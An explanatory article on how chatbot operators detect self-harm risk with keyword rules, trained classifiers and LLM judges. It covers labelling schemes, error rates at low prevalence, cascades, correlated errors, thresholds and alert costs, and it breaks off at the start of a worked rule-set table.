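# Detecting self-harm risk in chatbot conversations with pattern rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges

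## What the detectors look for and how they are arranged

Companies that offer chatbots to the public have to expect that some users will be thinking about suicide or self-harm. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of American adults who reported serious thoughts of suicide at about 13.2 million, or 5.2%. To notice such users, companies run detectors, which read a message or conversation and flag it if it may show risk. Three kinds are common: pattern rules, which are fixed tests on the text, such as keyword lists; trained classifiers, which are models fitted to labelled examples; and LLM judges, which are general large language models (LLMs) that label the conversation using written criteria. Many systems use more than one detector, and each is called a tier.

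In an invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot for help with an email to a manager about missed shifts and adds, "Not that it matters, they'd all be fine without me." The chatbot drafts the email. A few messages later the user writes, "I've been having thoughts of suicide," and then, "Anyway, can you make the email shorter?"

In this conversation, a keyword rule that includes the word "suicide" matches only the plain statement. It would also match a request for help with a school essay on suicide prevention. A trained classifier scores each message and flags those that score above a threshold set by the operator. It might give the hint about being fine without the user 0.35 and the plain statement 0.98 (both figures are made up), so it would flag the hint only if the threshold were below 0.35. The request for a shorter email scores close to zero unless the classifier also receives the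 earlier messages. An LLM judge with the whole transcript can connect the hint to the later statement, and can take into account that the person asking about the email disclosed suicidal thoughts a minute ago. It can also read too much into the hint, and it is slower and more expensive.

### Clinical terms and the labels that rest on them

Clinicians sort suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) by its content. Passive ideation is a wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. Active ideation is thinking about killing oneself. A plan is a specific idea of how to do it, and intent is some will to act. A person can have intent without a plan, so the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical interview that several labelling schemes borrow from, separates the two. *Psychometric validation of the Columbia-Suicide Severity rating scale in Spanish-speaking adolescents* lists its five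 levels of ideation: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts, active thoughts with a method but no intent, some intent without a specific plan, and a specific plan with intent. Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) is deliberately hurting oneself with no wish to die. *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* uses a definition of suicide attempt that requires at least some wish to die.

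Not all datasets divide passive from active ideation at the same point on the scale. *Love and Suicide* follows the usual reading, with one passive level and four active ones. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a set of Reddit posts labeled by mental health professionals, counts levels one to three as passive and only the top two as active. A post about thoughts of killing oneself, with no intent or plan, is therefore active ideation under the usual reading but passive ideation in *CRADLE Bench*. Two detectors with the same reported score on "active ideation" may have been scored against different definitions of it.

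Messages that mention suicide without expressing a present risk to the writer, such as those about past events, are harder to label. Byun and colleagues tagged each crisis label as ongoing or past. In their test set, which also covers abuse and assault, 209 of the 484 crisis labels are past. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) counts discussion of a past attempt as self-harm risk when it is linked to current ideation. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026) labels both past and present signals in Russian social media posts.

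Talk about other people causes similar problems. CRADLE Bench and the Russian dataset both exclude it. In *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021), some users mentioned, for example, a relative's suicide to show sympathy with another poster. Annotators put these users in a separate class because counting them as suicidal would create false positives. The researchers then dropped that class, which left 448 of the original 500 users and presumably made the test easier. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, deliberately includes users who are worried about someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide, in its detection because a helpline may be useful there too. The correct label therefore depends partly on what the flag is for.

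Figurative language is the remaining difficulty. The MindGuard scheme classes "I'm drowning in work" as safe, and a person would rarely misread it. Jokes and memes are less clear. *FigSIM* (2026), a dataset of suicide memes, needed two pilot rounds of 50 memes each, with four annotators and regular meetings to settle disagreements, before its labelling scheme was ready.

Even clinicians who use the same labelling scheme disagree. Three psychologists labelled the MindGuard test conversations and were unanimous on 94.4% of user messages, but most of those messages were plainly safe. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.57. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two clinical psychology trainees rated severity. They chose the same level for 59 of 94 items and were within one level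 of each other on 89. A detector's score against labels like these therefore depends partly on how closely it matches the judgment of the particular clinicians who assigned them.

### The three tiers

A pattern rule is a test written by hand that may look for a word or for a match to a regular expression, a formula that covers a family of strings such as several spellings of one phrase. It runs almost instantly, gives the same answer every time, and anyone can see why it fired. Because it doesn't account for meaning, it misses wording that nobody anticipated and fires on essays, lyrics and news. This limitation doesn't matter when the question is literal. Lyu and colleagues used a regular expression to check whether a chatbot's reply contained the US emergency numbers 988 or 911. An LLM judge (Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model) given the same rule text but without that check flagged 55 of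 the 65 replies that already had a crisis resource as needing one.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and returns a risk score. Many recent ones are guard models, which are built from language models to label the messages going to or from a chatbot. MindGuard, from the company Sword Health, is one example. To train it, Farinhas and colleagues had one language model play a patient and another play a therapist, collected 5,812 user messages from the resulting conversations, and fine-tuned an existing guard model on them. The risk score comes from the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe" when it writes its label. The team produced the training labels by running an LLM judge five times on each conversation and taking the majority answer, so the classifier learns the judge's interpretation of the criteria, including its mistakes.

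An LLM judge needs no training examples of its own. Its operator writes down the criteria and asks for a label, often in a fixed format that other software can read. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a prompt whose first yes-or-no question is whether the text contains "a credible threat or expression of suicidal intent". A live judge does this while people are using the chatbot, and an evaluation judge grades a system afterwards. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) uses one judging step to assign the user's message to a crisis category and another to grade the chatbot's reply on a five-point scale. The line between judges and classifiers is blurred because some guard models also accept written policies. Farinhas and colleagues considered the larger models of this kind, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, too slow and expensive for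 real-time use, so they trained models with 4 and 8 billion.

### Where and when detectors run

Operators can run the tiers side by side or in a cascade, where a tier that needs less compute selects the texts for one that needs more. Either way, they also have to decide what each detector reads and when.

MindGuard labels only the user's messages, whereas Lyu and colleagues check the chatbot's reply. Their system asks a language model fifteen factual questions about the exchange, answers a sixteenth with the regular expression for emergency numbers, and applies fixed rules that the two clinicians finalised. For instance, if the user's message signals a crisis, the reply must contain a crisis resource. Checking the reply can catch bad answers that checking only the user's message would miss, but it still depends on interpreting that message correctly.

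A detector that reads one message at a time needs little compute but misses context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can be alarming after earlier signs of distress. Some of those signs may be in a different conversation, so OpenAI also has a model write short, temporary notes on safety-relevant history. MindGuard receives the preceding conversation along with each new message. The judge that labelled its training data could also read later messages, which no live detector can do. The share of unsafe cases also depends on whether messages or conversations are counted. In the MindGuard test set, 3.7% of user messages are unsafe (this includes risk of harm to others), but 25.4% of conversations contain at least one such message.

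A detector that has to shape the chatbot's next reply must finish before that reply is sent, so the user waits for it. A detector that runs alongside the chatbot adds no wait, but its flag may arrive after the reply has gone out. Checks made after the reply can use slow LLM judges and human readers, but any action to help the user then comes later.

### What a flag sets off

The mildest response is a banner with helpline details. Claude's banner comes from a detection system separate from the chatbot, and users can dismiss it. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says Anthropic would rather offer support needlessly than miss someone who could use it, which is sensible when a false alarm does so little harm.

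A flag can also change the reply or the model that writes it. In the MindGuard experiments, a flag inserted an instruction telling the chatbot to respond to a safety risk. Lyu and colleagues' system either adds a line of referral to the reply or replaces the reply. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI planned to move conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model.

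Other responses involve people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a sequence for adults who opt in: an automated flag, review by trained staff, then a brief message to a friend or relative the user has chosen. The company aims to finish the review within an hour. Alerts to parents are also spreading. In July, Constantin (2026) reported on Meta's version in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*. In November, Schenck (2026) found signs that Google was building one, described in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*. A mistaken message to a parent is much harder to take back than a mistaken banner, so there is good reason to set a stricter threshold for these messages or have a person review them first.

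These detectors supplement the chatbot's own behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude with rewards for appropriate answers in sensitive conversations and adds standing instructions, so Claude may point someone to a helpline even when no detector has fired. But OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots recognised distress well but still frequently failed to refer users to help. The failure that matters most to the user is an end-to-end miss, a risky conversation in which no part of the system, including the chatbot's reply, offers help.

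### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 conversations, and careful human readers have established that 50 of them show risk.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows risk | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that truly show risk, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is far higher than in real traffic. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of risky conversations that the detector flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 38 of 950, or 4%, and specificity is the share of them that it doesn't flag, 96%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 78, or about 51%. Lowering the threshold moves conversations from the "no flag" column to the "flag" column in both rows,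 so sensitivity and the false positive rate rise together.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from its highest value to its lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every risky case scores higher than every harmless one.

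A good AUROC can hide differences that users would notice. On the MindGuard test set, the larger MindGuard model reached 0.982 and Llama Guard 3 8B, a general-purpose guard model from Meta, reached 0.970, which looks like a tie. With thresholds that catch 90% of unsafe messages, though, MindGuard flagged 3.1% of the safe ones and Llama Guard 6.6%, about twice as many. (The set has only about 42 unsafe messages, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.)

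### Expressed risk and future behaviour

The detectors described so far try to recognise risk that a person expresses. Algorithms that instead try to predict what the person will do have a poor record. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Their precision ranged from 6% to 17%. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, rather than comparing selected cases with controls, the algorithms also missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

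Rarity explains much of this. For an algorithm whose sensitivity is ten times its false positive rate, Spittal and colleagues calculated a precision of 66% for repeat self-harm in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, where 16% of patients repeat it. For suicide in the general population, at one death per 10,000 people a year, the same algorithm's precision is 0.1%. Precision can be low even when AUROC is high. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a model reached an AUROC of 0.861 for suicide death, and the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths that followed, but only 0.26% of the patients in that group died by suicide within 90 days. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, a 2019 review by Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, found precision below 1% for suicide death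 in most models, according to a summary by SMI Adviser, a clinical information service. Critics have concluded that such tools have no clinical value, while *Suicide prediction models* (2019), which reviews the dispute, calls them "suboptimal".

We can learn little from these figures about how well a detector can recognise the statement "I've been having thoughts of suicide," because Spittal and colleagues excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal ideation. The algorithms they pooled worked mostly from health records, insurance claims and registries, and had to predict events weeks or months away. A chatbot detector works from the person's own words, which a clinician can also read to check the label. Hospitals might use a prediction to decide who gets intensive treatment, while many chatbot flags only bring up a phone number.

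Some of the lesson applies to chatbot detectors. Expressed risk is also rare in ordinary traffic, so these detectors can also have low precision, and a test set that is half risky and half harmless will overstate it. A correct flag doesn't predict an attempt, and a text detector has little to find when a person conceals suicidal thoughts. Risk is also harder to recognise when it isn't stated plainly. In their review of 11 studies, Elbarbary and colleagues found that chatbots' responses broadly matched expert judgement when risk was very low or very high, but consistently failed to distinguish between the levels in between.

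## How rarity, thresholds and combination determine errors and cost

In the worked example of 1,000 conversations, about half of the flags were correct, partly because 5% of the conversations showed risk. Risk is far rarer in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

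### Precision when risk is rare

Correct flags make up a share of all messages equal to sensitivity × prevalence. False flags make up a share equal to the false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is therefore

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

At OpenAI's estimated rate, 500 of every 1,000,000 messages show indicators of risk. MindGuard flagged 3.1% of safe messages at a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe ones. A detector with those error rates would flag 450 of the 500 risky messages and about 30,985 of the 999,500 harmless ones. Its precision would be 1.4%, or about one correct flag in 70. If 3.7% of messages were unsafe, as in MindGuard's own test set, the same detector's precision would be about 53%.

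Applying these error rates to general traffic assumes they stay the same, but they could be higher or lower. Psychologists playing patients wrote the test messages, so even the safe ones are often about stress or low mood. A question about a spreadsheet should be much easier to recognise as harmless, which would lower the false positive rate. But general traffic also contains lyrics, essays and crime fiction, which are mostly absent from therapy conversations and could raise it. The definitions also differ. Only about half of the unsafe messages in the MindGuard set concern self-harm (1.8% of all messages, against 1.9% for harm to others), while OpenAI's 0.05% covers only suicide.

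For half of the flags to be correct at 90% sensitivity, the detector could raise only 450 false flags per million messages, a false positive rate of 0.045%, or about one in 2,200 harmless messages. Detecting computer intrusions involves the same problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that intrusion detection software needs a very low false alarm rate because intrusions are so rare. Erbacher (2022) revisited this argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that most machine learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions reaching one in 1,000.

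*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports real results that can be checked against the formula. About 7% of its 1,800 test messages involve self-harm. On this test set, OpenAI's general moderation model had a sensitivity of 70.2% and a specificity of 82.9%, and its precision was 24.3%, as the formula predicts. A specialised filter from the health company Verily reached a precision of 95.3% on the same messages. With the same error rates, its precision would drop to about 12% at a prevalence of 0.05%, OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence of the test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models foresee unethical actions, recalculates precision at a realistic base rate, which it sets at 8% for malicious queries. That is 160 times OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages.

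OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote, which explains that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, and the example above makes it easy to see why. The detector flags 3.14% of messages, 63 times the share that truly show risk. If its false positive rate moved by just 0.1 percentage points, the number of flags would change by about 1,000, twice the number of risky messages. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this:

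prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

But the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in the false positive rate can cause an error larger than the result itself. The 0.05% is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Confirming flags or adding to them

Suppose an LLM judge now checks every message that the classifier flags, and the system acts only if the judge flags it too. If the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% on those messages (both figures are invented), it confirms an average of 427.5 of the 450 correct flags and about 310 of the 30,985 false ones. Precision rises from 1.4% to about 58%. Overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the judge rejects some correct flags and doesn't receive the 50 risky messages that the classifier missed.

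With a confirming tier, the combined rates are products:

sensitivity = classifier's sensitivity × judge's sensitivity on flagged messages

false positive rate = classifier's false positive rate × judge's false positive rate on flagged messages

The phrase "on flagged messages" matters because a harmless message that the classifier flags usually looks risky in some way, so it is harder to judge than a harmless message picked at random. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a real confirming tier of this kind in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. They paired a classifier trained by the MindGuard recipe with a "pass-gate", a GPT-5 model prompted to separate current risk from metaphor, exaggeration and reflection on past events.

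On prompts from a general safety dataset by NVIDIA, the pass-gate cut the false positive rate from 10.0% to 1.6%, letting through 16% of the classifier's false flags. On Reddit posts from CRADLE Bench, it cut the rate only from 7.5% to 5.9%, letting through 79%. Sensitivity fell by about one percentage point on each dataset. The invented judge lets through 1% of false flags. If the confirming tier in the million-message example did only as well as the pass-gate, precision would rise from 1.4% to about 8% with the NVIDIA figures and to just under 2% with the Reddit ones, so the 58% looks very optimistic.

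Human reviewers don't necessarily solve the problem either. Gaggle, a company that monitors students' school accounts, uses an algorithm to flag possible signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. Its staff review the flags and alert the school if they think the matter might be serious (Fortune, March 2025). An Associated Press analysis examined more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months (Fortune, August 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and over 200 were false alarms from homework. These alerts cover much more than self-harm, but Gaggle's staff had supposedly already screened them.

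The opposite arrangement acts when any tier raises a flag. *Beyond Simulations* describes one in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. According to *Beyond Simulations* (2026), the chatbot itself watches for risk and refers users to crisis services, while a separate classifier reads the user's text without seeing the chatbot's output and can bring up a banner on its own. Here the miss rates multiply, since a risky message escapes only if every tier misses it:

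sensitivity = 1 − (1 − classifier's sensitivity) × (1 − judge's sensitivity)

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − classifier's false positive rate) × (1 − judge's false positive rate)

The comparison below covers 1,000,000 messages, of which 500 are risky, and assumes that the judge's invented rates hold for all messages and that the two tiers err independently.

| Arrangement | Risky messages flagged | Risky messages missed | False flags | Precision |
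|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 450 | 50 | 30,985 | 1.4% |
| Judge must confirm | 427.5 | 72.5 | 310 | 58% |
| Either can flag | 497.5 | 2.5 | 40,670 | 1.2% |

Doctors combine tests in the same two ways. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call them the AND rule, or "believe the negative", and the OR rule, or "believe the positive". The AND rule can't be more sensitive than either test alone, and the OR rule can't be more specific than either. So a chatbot operator's choice between them depends on which error is worse for the action that follows.

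### Tiers that miss the same messages

The 2.5 misses in the last row of the table come from multiplying a 10% miss rate by a 5% one. This is valid only if the risky messages that the classifier misses are no harder for the judge than the ones it catches. Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence, meaning that among risky messages, and likewise among harmless ones, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, people often assume it because it makes the mathematics simpler and because test manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on others.

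Independence is a poor assumption for detectors that read the same text. Suppose that of 100 risky messages, 80 state the risk plainly and 20 only hint at it, for example by saying that everyone would be fine without the user. Two tiers each catch all 80 plain statements and half of the hints, so each has a sensitivity of 90%. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that both will miss one message in 100. But all the misses are among the hints. If the tiers' errors on hints are unrelated, both miss five messages. If they miss the same phrasings, both miss ten, and the second tier catches no messages that the first missed.

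The formulas can take this into account with a covariance, a number that is above zero when two tiers tend to succeed or fail on the same risky messages. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, uses these versions:

sensitivity if both must flag = (sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2) + covariance

sensitivity if either can flag = 1 − (miss rate 1 × miss rate 2 + covariance)

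When both tiers miss the same ten messages, the covariance is 0.09, and both formulas give 90%. Shared misses therefore remove the benefit of an any-tier system, but a confirming tier also loses fewer correct flags than multiplying the two rates would suggest. False alarms have their own covariance, which helps an any-tier system and hurts a confirming one. If the judge flags the same harmless posts as the classifier, it confirms the flags it was supposed to remove, which would explain the weak result on CRADLE Bench.

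Fanshawe and colleagues show the size of the effect with a bowel cancer test that patients took twice. One test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors were independent, acting on a positive result from either should catch 99.0% of cancers, but the observed figure was 90.0% because the repeat missed the same cancer as the first test. False alarms also overlapped among the 1,299 patients without cancer, so specificity was 86.4% instead of the predicted 81.1%. With only ten cancers, the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 98.2%), but the pattern is what one would expect from repeating the same test.

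Using different language models doesn't guarantee different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli summarised the overlap with a formula for the effective number of independent votes:

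effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges and the correlation is between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The task was unrelated to self-harm, and the judges in a panel are more alike than keyword rules, a classifier and a judge are. Still, these figures are a reason not to treat agreement between models as strong confirmation.

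Some chatbot systems use components that aren't independent of each other. An LLM judge labelled MindGuard's training data, so a judge added later to check MindGuard may well interpret borderline messages the same way. Areias and colleagues used GPT-5 both as the pass-gate and as one of the two chatbots they tested. If such a model fails to recognise a hint as a judge, it may also overlook it when writing the reply, so the whole system misses it. Ash's separate classifier avoids some of this dependence, but running without access to the chatbot's output doesn't by itself make its errors independent. Tiers that use different information, such as the current message in one and earlier conversations in the other, probably have a better chance of making independent errors.

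Dependence also makes sensitivity harder to measure. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among cases the first caught and less sensitive among those it missed. A judge that does well on messages the classifier flagged may therefore do much worse on the risky ones it missed. To find out, someone has to read unflagged messages. In the million-message example, the classifier leaves 50 risky messages among roughly 968,600 unflagged ones, so a reader would have to go through about 19,000 on average to find one miss.

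### The cost and delay of a cascade

A confirming tier makes a natural cascade, because the judge needs to read only what the classifier flags. The expected cost per message is

cost = classifier's cost + share passed on × judge's cost

The share of messages the classifier passes to the judge is the denominator of the precision formula, 3.14% in the example. If a classifier call costs 1 unit and a judge call costs 100 (an invented ratio), the cascade costs 1 + 0.0314 × 100, or about 4.1 units per message, compared with 100 for running the judge on every message. The judge still costs about three times as much as the classifier in total, and 98.6% of the messages it receives are harmless. The cost of the cascade therefore depends mostly on the classifier's false positive rate and barely on the number of people at risk.

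*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tests for neglected tropical diseases, recommends the usual order: a highly sensitive test for everyone, then a more specific and possibly more expensive one for those who test positive. Sensitivity matters most in the first test because later tests cannot recover the cases it misses. At a threshold that catches 95% of unsafe messages, MindGuard's false positive rate was 5.4%. With this setting, the judge would receive about 54,400 messages per million instead of 31,400, and the cost would rise from 4.1 to 6.4 units. If the judge kept its invented rates, overall sensitivity would return to about 90% and precision would be around 46%. An operator with a good judge can therefore set a lower classifier threshold than one who acts on the classifier's flags directly.

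An any-tier system saves far fewer judge calls. The judge can skip messages the classifier has flagged, but it must still run on the other 97%. In the example, it would make about 968,600 calls to find 47.5 more risky messages, or roughly 20,000 calls for each, and more if it tends to miss the same messages as the classifier. A judge used only to confirm the classifier's flags removes nearly one false flag per call. This is a strong practical reason to put expensive judges behind a filter, even though the system will still miss the risky messages that the filter misses.

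Each stage, including human review of the remaining flags, adds its cost per message multiplied by the share of messages that reach it. At one minute per flag, also an invented figure, a person would need about 524 hours per million messages to read all of the classifier's flags, but only 12 hours to read those the judge confirmed. Money spent on detection could also be used elsewhere. Fortune reported that the schools of Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one extra counselor.

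The average delay has the same form as the cost:

average delay = classifier's delay + share passed on × judge's delay

With invented delays of 0.05 seconds for the classifier and 2 seconds for the judge, the average delay is 0.11 seconds. About 97% of messages take 0.05 seconds, and the rest take 2.05. The slower group includes 90% of the risky messages, so people at risk wait 1.85 seconds on average. An operator should therefore check the delay of the slowest messages as well as the mean. If an any-tier system has to wait for both detectors before it replies to an unflagged message, almost every message takes as long as the slower detector, because almost all messages are harmless and trigger no early flag.

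Human review takes much longer than automated detection, so ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature delays only the notification until the review is done. According to OpenAI, as soon as the automated system raises a flag, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

A detector may also flag risk one or more messages late. Faster computers won't remove this delay, and two seconds of computing time hardly matters next to it. Areias and colleagues compared the first flag in 264 simulated risky conversations with the first message that at least one psychologist had marked as risky. The two coincided in 55.3% of the conversations. The flag came one user message late in 14.0% and two or more late in 20.8%.

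### Where to set the threshold

A threshold can follow from the costs of the two kinds of error. Let r be the probability that a message shows risk, A the cost of acting on a harmless message, and M the cost of failing to act on a risky one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × A, since it does harm only if the message is harmless. Not acting has an expected cost of r × M. Acting is better when

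r > A / (A + M)

M is the benefit lost by not acting, not the whole harm of a suicide. A banner with a phone number will leave many people's situation unchanged, so its M is smaller, but its A is also very small. If failing to show a useful banner is 1,000 times as bad as showing a needless one, the system should show it whenever the probability of risk is above about 0.1%. If missing a chance to help by messaging a relative is only four times as bad as sending a needless alert, the threshold for that message is 20%. Both ratios are invented, and reasonable people would choose others, but it is hard to think of values that would give the two actions the same threshold.

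In the example, 1.4% of the classifier's flags are correct, which is well above the threshold for showing a banner but far below the threshold for alerting a relative. Adding a judge as good as the hypothetical one would raise that share to 58%. A judge with the error rates of the real pass-gate would raise it to only 8% or 2%, so the system would still need something more before it contacted anyone.

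A classifier's score usually can't be used as r, because classifiers learn from data in which risk is common. For example, Farinhas and colleagues report that 38% of the messages in MindGuard's training set were unsafe. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of risk in that mixture. The text has then raised the odds of risk from about 0.6 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of about 15. Starting from a prevalence of 0.05%, the same text gives a probability of only about 0.7%. This calculation holds only if the harmless and risky messages each resemble those in training. An operator has to make this correction or set the threshold by testing on real traffic.

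One can also compare thresholds directly, without probabilities. Moving MindGuard from 90% to 95% sensitivity would find 25 more risky messages per million and add about 23,000 false flags, or 920 for each extra find. For a banner, this is just worth doing, because 920 is below the 1,000-to-1 ratio above. For messages to relatives, it would clearly not be justified. However, these estimates rest on little data, because five percentage points of sensitivity in the MindGuard test set is about two messages.

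A threshold can also require several flags. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes alerts that go to parents only after a teen makes a few Instagram searches about suicide or self-harm within a short period. Requiring repetition reduces false alerts, because false flags accumulate over a conversation. The average conversation in the MindGuard test set has about 17 user messages. At a false positive rate of 3.1% per message, a harmless conversation of that length has a 41% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 1.5% chance of three or more, assuming that the errors are independent. In practice they will cluster, since a user discussing a crime novel may set off the detector repeatedly. A rule that requires several flags will also miss a person who mentions suicidal thoughts once and then goes back to editing an email.

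How much harm a false alarm does is disputed. Anthropic would rather show its banner needlessly than miss someone, and OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to alerting parents, which is more intrusive. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepts that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, but considers it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. Trained staff review those cases before parents are alerted. Meta also errs on the side of caution, though it worries that too many notifications would make them less useful to parents.

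Farinhas and colleagues argue that treating every emotional statement as unsafe can disrupt rapport and make people less willing to disclose. The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) offers some support. It describes students in Lawrence who stop to consider their words and ask each other, "Will this get Gaggled?" But Gaggle, the tool, can delete their work or report them to staff, and a helpline banner does neither, so the example applies mostly to flags that reach other people.

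Showing a banner once when it isn't needed probably does little harm, but that is less certain of the fifth in a week, particularly if the user was talking about ordinary sadness. Areias and colleagues found no significant loss of rapport when their system changed GPT-5's replies in risky conversations, but they didn't evaluate how false flags affected safe ones. Any effect on disclosure would also be hard to spot in tests. If alarms made users more guarded, they would disclose less and less to the chatbot, but the detector's sensitivity on a fixed test set would stay the same.

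## Tests of keyword and pattern rules on labelled text

A list of phrases takes less compute than any other first tier for a cascade. Whether it catches enough depends on how much work went into it and how closely the messages resemble those its writers expected.

### Building a pattern tier

Software first normalises the text so that one rule covers many spellings. It changes capitals to lower case, restores missing apostrophes ("dont" becomes "don't") and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It may also reduce words to their dictionary form. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) did this in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* for a filter on patients' messages at the telehealth company Cerebral, so that "ran", "runs" and "run" counted as one word.

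The word lists come from several sources. *SAGE* (2026) describes a lexicon of more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories, based partly on clinical questionnaires about depression and the feeling of being a burden. In *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models*, GPT-4 Turbo produced phrases for 49 known risk factors, and clinical experts then validated them. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) merged older lists, revised them using Reddit posts and 12,000 entries that teenagers had typed on their phones, and added slang such as "unalive" and "kms" (short for "kill myself").

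Regular expressions control where a match may occur. A rule for "die" needs word boundaries, or it will also match "diet". Bloom and colleagues left the fragment "sui" without boundaries to catch more variants, though by itself it also matches "suitcase". Where a single word caused too many false alarms, they replaced it with longer phrases or required a second word from another list.

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) found that negation and self-reference were among the features that helped a trained model recognise suicidality in 1,348 sessions from a German youth crisis line. A simple negation rule cancels a match when "not" comes just before it. That works for "I'm not suicidal" but would be a mistake for "I'd rather not be alive", where "not" helps express the risk. A first-person check, which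 looks for words like "I" and "my", can narrow another rule's matches but can't replace that rule. In *Exploring the Role of First-Person Singular Pronouns in Detecting Suicidal Ideation*, a 2024 study of 319 clinical interviews, models built on pronouns reached an AUROC of only 0.57.

The rules can give each match points and flag a message only when its total reaches a threshold. In the crisis counselling conversations used to test the GPT-4 lexicon, active ideation was a stronger sign of imminent risk than passive ideation or low mood, which is a reason to give it more points. An exclusion list removes known harmless phrases, such as film titles, before matching starts.

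Each language needs its own keyword and pattern rules. Slang rarely translates directly, and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so rules that depend on word boundaries also have to change.

### Eight messages and one small rule set

An invented rule set shows how these parts interact. It normalises the text and deletes the phrase "suicide prevention". A word starting with "suicid" scores 2 points unless "not" comes directly before it. "Don't want to be here" scores 2, "hopeless" scores 1, and any first-person word adds 1. The rule set flags text that scores at least 3 points. "Risk" in the table means present risk to the writer.

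| Message | Risk? | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
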